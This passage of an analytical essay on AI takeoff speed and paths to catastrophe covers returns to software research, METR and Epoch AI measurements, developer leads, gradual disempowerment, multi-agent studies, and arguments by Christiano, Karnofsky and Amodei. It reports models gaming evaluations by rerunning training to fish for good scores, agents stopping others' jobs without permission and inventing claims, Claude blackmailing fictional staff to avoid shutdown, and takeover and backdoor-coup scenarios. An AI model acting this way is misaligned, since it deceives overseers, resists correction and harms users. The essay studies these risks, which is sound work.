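| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Four doublings take more than 16 months in the fading case and about five and a half months in the accelerating one. The accelerating pattern can't continue forever, because it would produce infinitely many doublings within eight months, and there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

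Forethought summarises the race between more researchers and harder problems in one number, *r*, the return to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many AIs are there to do it, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 they speed up, and below 1 they slow down.

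Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in the slower case, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, which Forethought suggested might be similar to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware combined. Progress could therefore be fast even if *r* is below 1. A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, accordingly treats the initial speed-up from automation as a separate quantity from *r*.

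None of this requires a sudden jump, since each system could be only slightly better than the one before.

### Estimates of the return, and what could hold it down

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought relied largely on work by Epoch AI, whose central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

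These figures measure efficiency, meaning how little computing power or data a program needs for a given result. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements that people make after the main training. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and the AIs in the model do not. Progress slows at 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and accelerates at 2, where each takes about 71 per cent as long. Forethought considered an explosion "at least decently likely" and said that nobody could be confident either way.

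Computing power matters because AI researchers test ideas by training models. Doubling the number of AIs without adding chips doesn't double the number of experiments they can run. Suppose that in the accelerating case above, doubling the number of AIs raises their output by only 40 per cent. The first three doublings then take 2, 2.1 and 2.3 months, so progress slows even though the problems are no harder than before.

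But better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and AIs might choose experiments more carefully. Researchers can sometimes use small systems to predict how a large one will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. These replies are reasonable, but they concern what AIs might do, and they can't be tested against Forethought's historical figures.

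Training time could also limit the pace, since doublings can't shrink to days if each new generation takes months to train. Forethought argues that developers could use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make a run a third as long and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

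*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that estimates of *r* in general rest on weak data and on models that leave out important factors, although it finds some evidence for an *r* above 1. It recommends experiments to settle the question. A commenter would prefer to study what stops AI from doing the actual work, such as its need for many examples and its difficulty in learning on the job.

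By 2025, fast takeoff had an explicit model behind it, with a number that people could try to measure. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson had mostly argued from historical analogies. The model didn't settle their dispute, but knowing that number would help to settle it.

### Measurements up to December 2026

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. It times how long skilled people take, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a figure for the best model each year:

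| Year | Task length at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 (by May) | about 12 hours |

That is more than ten doublings in about four years. Progress has also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave the doubling time as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It also noted no very large jumps, although companies had done several much larger training runs. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the doubling time at four to four and a half months.

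AI's ability to complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily mean that AI research is moving faster. METR studied research speed directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

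Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main statistical estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

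Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall judgment and to say that redactions had affected the case for it, but readers have to trust METR's assessment of the redacted evidence.

A smaller METR study is easier to interpret. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, with help from either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

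AI does much worse when it has to come up with the idea itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

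Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If AIs doing research behave like this, people have to check all their work, which removes some of the time saved. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but added that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

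*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question in each of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results.

AI can speed up research considerably and still be unable to do it alone. If a project has ten steps that each take people a month, and AI does five of them almost instantly, the project takes five months instead of ten. If AI does nine, it takes one month, and if AI does all ten, the project no longer has to wait for people. Steady progress from one step to the next could therefore produce a very abrupt change in speed at the end. METR's estimate for Anthropic is compatible with AI doing about half of such steps, and Epoch AI's test suggests that people were still needed to invent useful methods.

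OpenAI has found the same unevenness in its own work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up its researchers and where the agents still perform poorly. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, so better tests may be hard to build.

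Forethought's model also assumes that better software can drive progress without more chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides some support for this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed. But he still thought computing power might be the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic may have needed many chips to discover algorithms that use few of them, in which case *r* would fall if the supply of chips stopped growing.

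### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2040

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best humans without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

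They took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

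The size of this change is a reason for caution. When a model assigns an event less than a 4 per cent chance and the event happens, the model may be wrong in ways that also affect its next forecast, and Lifland and colleagues had no firm explanation of what had gone wrong. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. By November they thought the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The update relies so heavily on METR's report that it doesn't count as separate evidence for the same conclusion.

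Other well-informed people expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is well below the AI Futures Project's odds, but still too high to ignore.

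### Which claim has regained support

Learning that people accepted a belief on trust removes its support, but later evidence can still show that the belief was at least partly right. Suppose a new tenant finally turns the boiler dial to 4 and water drips from the valve. That tenant now has a good reason to leave the dial at 3, though the earlier tenants had none. The drip doesn't show that the boiler would burst at 5.

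Of the three claims about speed, fast continuous progress has regained support in this way. People can now argue for it without relying on Bostrom or Yudkowsky, by citing shorter doubling times, an AI company whose progress has roughly doubled in speed, and estimates of *r* that make further acceleration quite plausible. Maya, who had lowered her probability of a fast takeoff to 0.1, might judge this evidence four times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't. Her odds would then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 0.31, and her estimate of the total risk would rise too.

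The new evidence supports a takeoff over months or a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. It gives very little support to a takeoff within days, or to one that a few programmers in a basement set off with a single insight. The acceleration METR measured was gradual and happened at a large company with enormous data centres.

Some of the new evidence comes from people who already believed in fast takeoff. Kokotajlo, for example, co-wrote both *AI 2027* and the forecast that now supports it, which is a fair reason to discount the forecast. But the benchmark scores don't depend on his judgment, and Epoch AI published results that pointed the other way. The evidence that Anthropic redacted is the weakest, because outsiders can't tell how much METR staff's expectations influenced their interpretation of it.

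The idea of a sudden jump has not regained support. AI has improved through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, much as Christiano expected in 2018. A jump is still possible, particularly if research speeds up abruptly once AI can do the final step. But nothing METR or Epoch AI has measured so far looks like a jump, so people who expect one have to argue from cases like the first transatlantic flight.

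A forecast of slow progress is harder to defend than it was in 2020, though the evidence doesn't rule it out. Its defenders can argue that inventing new methods will remain hard to automate for many years, or that a shortage of chips will keep *r* well below 1. Erdil's median of 2040 is for when full automation arrives. AI could still improve very quickly after that, so the median is not a forecast of slow takeoff.

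## Whether catastrophe requires one dominant AI

In the classic scenario, a fast takeoff gives one AI a decisive strategic advantage. But people could also lose control of the future without any single AI taking it from them.

### How a lead becomes decisive

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival follows the same path. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is two doublings ahead, so its AI is 2² = 4 times as capable. If capability doubles every two weeks, the leader is 13 doublings ahead, and its AI is 2¹³ = 8,192 times as capable.

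The first pace is roughly the recent one. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts the doubling time of "effective training compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better software, at about three months. The two-week pace is hypothetical. Nobody knows how large a gap would be decisive, but a fourfold gap probably wouldn't let a company defeat an army, while an eight-thousandfold gap might. The same head start can therefore matter far more when progress is faster, which is why Bostrom thought a singleton more likely after a fast takeoff.

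Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead could be decisive even without sudden progress. He assumed that AI would transform the world like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that during the last 300 years, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If change were 10 times faster, a lead of three years would be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, about four months would be. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would get such an advantage.

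Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which ignored that leads tend to shrink as progress speeds up. If the leader has 100 secret discoveries and its rivals make 200 discoveries a year, the rivals need six months to catch up. If AI lets them make 2,000 a year, they need only 18 days, and the leader would need 1,000 secrets to stay six months ahead. The 8,000-fold gap therefore appears only if the rival stays six months behind, which is much more likely if each company makes its own discoveries and keeps them secret.

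Once AI does the research, the gap between a leader and a rival can still shrink if *r*, the return to software research, is below 1. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, so a rival that stays six months behind is fewer and fewer doublings behind. Some people instead expect any gap to keep growing. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes this expectation as part of a "dominance doctrine", on which even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

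A country might also gain a decisive advantage through economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models an economy whose growth rate rises with its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the pace. Take two economies that start at 60 and 40, with k at 1/600 and t in years. After five years they produce 120 and 60, and after nine years 600 and 100. The larger economy began with 60 per cent of the total and now has 86 per cent.

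Trade weakens this argument, because smaller countries that trade with one another grow like one large economy. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought argued that AI could plausibly raise the American share to about 70 per cent, judging by how much Britain's share rose during the Industrial Revolution.

Forethought was more convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. If American companies sell AI services to German factories, the new machines are in Germany, where others can study them. Forethought tentatively concluded that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A reader commented on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that spying and copying happen at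 human speed, so they wouldn't become 100 times faster just because the leader did. That is a good point about human spies, but the countries that are behind would also have AI to help them copy.

How concentrated power becomes also depends on what drives the acceleration. Forethought thinks power could end up with one company if better software alone drives progress, since that company could do everything on chips it already has. If progress also requires better chips, the leader depends on suppliers in places such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. If it requires many new factories and power plants, still more countries share power.

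### How close the developers are

In late 2026 no company is far ahead in public. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the October scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 169, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The next models to lead the index also came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

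In the spring, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind on average, or eight points on the index. At that rate, Google's three-point gap with the leaders would equal about six weeks.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days from when a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score to the open-weight model's release. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. By 3 December, a month after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The lag may be longer for some dangerous abilities. Mantell and Stewart reported six to seven months in cybersecurity.

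The followers keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale and says it considerably shortens their development times. The agencies belong to a government competing with China, but there is other evidence. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

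This is good evidence that nobody has an overwhelming lead among released models, but weaker evidence about what companies have in private. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra without ever releasing it. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" as progress sped up. If they did, rivals would lose one of their main ways of catching up, because they can't distil a model they can't use.

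A 93-day lag could also be harmful if progress sped up. At the recent pace, capability doubles about once in that time, so the leader is roughly twice as capable as the follower. If capability doubled every two weeks and the lag stayed the same, the leader would be about 100 times as capable. We can't tell from the 2026 figures whether the lag would stay the same.

### Losing control without a takeover

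States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this dependence on people has helped keep institutions working in people's interests, and that AI could end it without any system plotting against anyone.

Companies replace workers with cheaper AI, so people earn a shrinking share of income and have less influence over what the economy produces. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines can more easily ignore protests, as can some oil-rich states that rely little on taxing their citizens. AI also comes to write most of what people read and to keep many of them company, which gives it more influence over what they believe and want. These changes reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws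 that allow more of it.

People might accept every step in handing their roles to AI. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI, and Amadori and colleagues describe the same pressure on armies that fear a less hesitant enemy. This requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role on which their influence depends, but it doesn't require a sudden jump, a singleton or a utility maximiser.

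One objection is that people could keep control without jobs, by voting, owning shares and taxing AI companies. But voting and property rights protect people only while somebody enforces them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that those with the power to do so will have less reason to. A stronger objection is that people would have time to notice a gradual change, and governments have sometimes agreed to give up something profitable, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. However, they would have to act before AI companies became too influential to regulate, and each country would worry about falling behind the others.

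In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

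If a cyberattack shut down the electricity grid, a country where people trust the government and engineers know how to run the grid by hand would have the lights back on in a week. The same attack could lead to hunger and violence in a country where nobody believes official announcements and the only people who could restart the grid retired years ago. But the core claim requires permanent harm, and societies have recovered from terrible wars and famines. The last step of Kasirzadeh's argument, that the harm becomes irreversible, is the hardest to establish.

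### Would competing AIs restrain one another?

If many AIs exist, one that misbehaves may have to get past the others. A bank's AI could block a theft by another company's AI, and a government's AI could report an attempted coup. This is a good reason to think a sudden takeover is less likely when no single AI dominates. But this argument holds only if the other AIs notice the misbehaviour, have something to gain from stopping it and don't decide to join in.

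Even then, AIs that restrain one another may not protect people. Medieval barons often kept each other from becoming too powerful, but peasants still had little say in how they were ruled. Competition also can't prevent gradual disempowerment, because it is the main reason companies and armies would keep handing control to AIs.

Replacing many AI projects with one dominant project reduces some dangers and increases others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, compares a world of lightly regulated private companies with one in which the United States runs a single national project. It rates the risk of losing control as high in both. It rates the risk of misuse as high with many companies and low with the national project, but it gives the national project a high risk of war and of a permanent authoritarian regime. These ratings are the judgments of people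 who would prefer to halt AI development altogether, but they show that MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, doesn't treat a singleton as necessary for catastrophe.

### What groups of AI agents do

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents look after the common interest when they work in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between safety and money because no program could meet both requirements. With 28 cases among 100 patients,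 catching 95 per cent means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

Teams of agents chose worse than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for the two weakest models. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, however. In the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

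Agents in the sepsis teams tended to stick to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it would harm patients, or to fix it once they knew. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap fell from 24 points to about 4. The behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task. Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

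Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents in 77 scenarios where users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget, a queue for merging code or a clinic's calendar. In some runs one agent served all the users, and in others each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows the average result as a percentage of the best possible result.

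| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents often overrode one another, and more than half of the runs with Claude models included a made-up claim about someone. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

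Both studies count against the hope that groups of AIs will automatically keep each other safe. They are less informative about a takeover, because poor coordination makes accidents more likely but would also make it harder for agents to conspire. Poor coordination may also be temporary. With better instructions, the Opus 5 agents at the clinic scored 95 per cent, more than the single agent had. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and neither study gave the agents a chance to take lasting power.

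The results also give companies a practical reason to centralise. If agents perform better with one in charge than as equals, many organisations will set them up that way. Thousands of organisations doing this would not produce a singleton, but it would leave fewer independent agents to object when something goes wrong.

### Many copies of one model

A world with millions of AI agents may contain only a few different models. Suppose ten AI inspectors each miss a fault 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If the inspectors are copies of one model and always miss the same faults, the chance is still 20 per cent.

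Real copies tend to make the same mistakes. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between roads. When they added one sentence to a routing tip, warning that others might follow it, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't all settle on one road. When people joined the groups, they increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

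A small difference between copies of a model can help them use more of their shared capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared capacity for eight jobs. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents completed 5.1 jobs on average when all nine saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.3 when each saw a different number. But different numbers did not change the choices of another model, Haiku.

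The traffic experiment suggests that copies of one model can act alike without acting together. The 50 agents behaved the same way even though each would have done better by leaving the others. Some people argue that enough copies would amount to a singleton, but for that the copies would have to coordinate, by dividing up work and keeping to a plan. Copies that share a flaw could still do enormous damage without coordinating if they all failed on the same day, for example by approving the same faulty instruction at every power company. This possibility replaces the old assumption that catastrophe requires a singleton.

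The assumption would still hold if copies of an AI recognised a shared aim, trusted one another and cooperated against people. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did work together, but their task gave them the same target. To show that copies would cooperate because of a shared aim of their own, researchers would need to find them cooperating across different users and companies on something nobody assigned.

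### A few people with obedient AI

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and enough of them could stop the attempt by refusing. If AI operates the weapons and runs the ministries, a few people might not need anyone else's cooperation. Amadori and colleagues describe the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overrides every other authority. An engineer or a hacker could do this through a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes the system obey them.

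The plotters would only need to be strong enough to overpower one government, not ahead of the whole world. Forethought suggests that a small group that had taken over the United States could then use obedient AI to block the trade that spreads technology, and so outgrow everyone else. A singleton could therefore emerge without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, though the plan could fail if the coup failed, other countries copied the technology anyway, or they intervened.

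The singleton would then be a group of people, and the AI would do what they wanted. This danger differs from the classic scenario, in which the AI takes control for itself. It doesn't directly support the core claim, because some people would still be in control, however badly they treated everyone else. It would support the claim only if the rulers used AI to kill nearly everybody or later lost control of it.

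The two dangers may also call for conflicting precautions. A company worried about misaligned AI may want a model that always obeys its operators, while a company worried about a coup needs one that will refuse some of its operators' orders.

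## The case for risk restated without the assumptions, and the charge that it is vague or keeps shifting

Several people have argued for the core claim without assuming a sudden jump, a singleton or a utility maximiser. Their arguments need other assumptions, and critics complain that proponents keep changing their reasons for the same conclusion.

### Christiano's two stories

Christiano described two ways in which people could lose control. In the first, AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they want. For example, a city can more easily train an AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime. At first both fall, but then the AI finds that it can also lower the reported figure by discouraging complaints and hiding police failures. People notice and improve the measure, and the AI finds another gap. Christiano expected people to keep up for a while. Eventually, though, the system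 becomes too complicated to correct without more AI, which also pursues something measurable. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second story is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because good scores would bring it more influence. If people then give responsibility to the systems that seem nicest, an influence-seeking system does best by seeming nice. These systems stay useful until the world depends on AI so heavily that people could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war or cyberattack sets off the first failures, and the influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating.

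Together the stories assume that:

- people hand most important decisions to AI, because anyone who holds back falls behind
- people cannot keep correcting the measures as fast as AI learns to exploit them
- in the second story, training produces influence-seekers and testing does not remove them
- enough of these systems fail together that nobody can contain the damage.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Such systems are more likely because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But training changes a system gradually, so the system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to fake doing so.

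In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano explained why people could not simply take back the decisions they had handed to AI. Once 100 billion AI "employees" are doing the world's work, nobody else can do it, and the AIs are powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to remove them. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his rough estimate that failing to align AI makes the future 10 per cent worse in expectation, a figure he said he had made up. That could mean a 10 per cent chance of losing everything or a 20 per cent chance of losing half.

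### Hanson's objection from economics

Economists have studied delegation for decades. They call the person who delegates a task the "principal" and the one who does it the "agent". An agent who knows things the principal cannot see can do less than promised or charge more than necessary, and economists call the agent's extra gain an "agency rent".

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson read Christiano as predicting that smarter AI would increase these rents and failures so much that people would end up disastrously worse off. He knew of nothing in the economic literature to support this. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and they still find only modest losses. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers to run the kingdom, and doubted that cleverer ministers would leave the child worse off.

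Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put the objection to Christiano and reported his answer in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). He expected AIs to collect ordinary rents, not unusually large ones, and become a rich and powerful group that people might later have to compete with or fight. Suppose people own everything in an economy worth 100. AI raises its value to 1,000, of which people own 400 and AIs control 600. People are four times as rich as before, but their share of influence has fallen from 100 to 40 per cent. Economic models of delegation estimate how much agents can gain, but they don't predict what agents will do with their gains.

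Carlier and Davidson also found that economists had rarely studied principals who understand less than their agents. They knew of only two such papers after a long search and conversations with specialists. Most principal-agent models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract. A young king with clever ministers does well as long as other people would stop them from deposing him. Nobody stopped the uncle governing for Edward V of England, who was twelve, from taking the throne in 1483.

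Hanson therefore misses what Christiano meant, but he does identify a step that needs support. The argument requires AIs to accumulate influence as a group and then use it against people. Carlier and Davidson noted that competition might prevent AIs from accumulating this influence, because anyone can copy an AI cheaply and rival AIs would undercut one another.

Hanson also thought it was too early to work on the problem, much as it would have been too early to worry about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. That argument was more convincing before AI agents existed. A comment under his post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economists' framework to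 teams in which one AI assigns work to others that might deceive it.

### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, also dropped the assumption of superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposed that a company builds an AI about as capable as a person working remotely. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that the computers used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He argued that the copies could earn money and use it to rent more computers. They could also pay or trick people to get their help, find a place where people couldn't switch them off, and build weapons.

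He deliberately left out why AIs would do this. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and argued only that the AIs could succeed. In his view, that should worry people before they know anything about an AI's motives, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried.

This shifts some of the burden of proof, but it doesn't make a takeover likely. Most countries have an army that could overthrow the government, and most of those armies never try. People trust them because they know a lot about how soldiers behave and what restrains them, but they know much less about AI. Karnofsky's answer to the idea that AIs would keep each other in check also relies on his starting assumption. If AIs are willing to cooperate against people, having many of them is no protection.

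### Human-like AI as a rival

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Salib accepts much of the criticism of the classic arguments. Salib had even argued in 2024 that a rational AI might not want to improve itself, because it could not be sure a more powerful successor would share its goals.

The essay gives two new reasons for concern. The first is that developers now train models to reach correct answers by whatever reasoning works, which could undo some of the human-likeness that language models get from imitating people. DeepMind trained the game-playing program AlphaZero in much the same way, and its moves can look alien to human players. The second is that even if AI stays human-like, people and AIs could compete over scarce resources and sometimes fight, as people do with each other. Fighting is especially likely when each side expects the other to attack first.

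Both reasons still depend on AIs having aims of their own that they pursue over time. The second also depends on AIs responding to incentives and being strong enough for violence to be a real option.

### Amodei's four ingredients

Amodei thinks the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is dangerous. A system has agency if it acts in the world by itself, and coherence if it keeps pursuing the same thing. He says nobody needs a "specific narrow story" about what goes wrong to see the danger. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players. None of these models would be acting on the idea that power helps with any goal.

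All four ingredients are in the founding texts. Good wrote about intelligence in 1965, Omohundro assumed agency and coherence, and Yudkowsky doubted that people could control the result. There is now evidence for some of them, since AI is becoming more capable and companies sell agents. The evidence about control is more mixed. Amodei reports that in experiments Claude, his company's model, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down. Critics say that such experiments leave a model little choice. He answers that ordinary training might do the same, in ways that people recognise only afterwards.

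Coherence is the ingredient closest to the old utility maximiser, and it has the least support. Amodei points out that AI systems have to become more coherent to finish longer tasks, but this applies to tasks that people assign. A catastrophe would require a system to be just as persistent about something nobody assigned, and Hägele and colleagues found that models' mistakes became less consistent the longer they worked.

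The argument also requires that people fail to fix the problem in time, a fifth ingredient that Amodei doesn't list. He gives a reason to fear this. Flaws in a model's training may first appear when it becomes more powerful than people, because it can then do many things that earlier models could not, including hiding what it does. This brings back something like the old sudden jump, because behaviour may change abruptly when misbehaving starts to benefit the model, even if capability rises smoothly.

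### Whether there is only one chance

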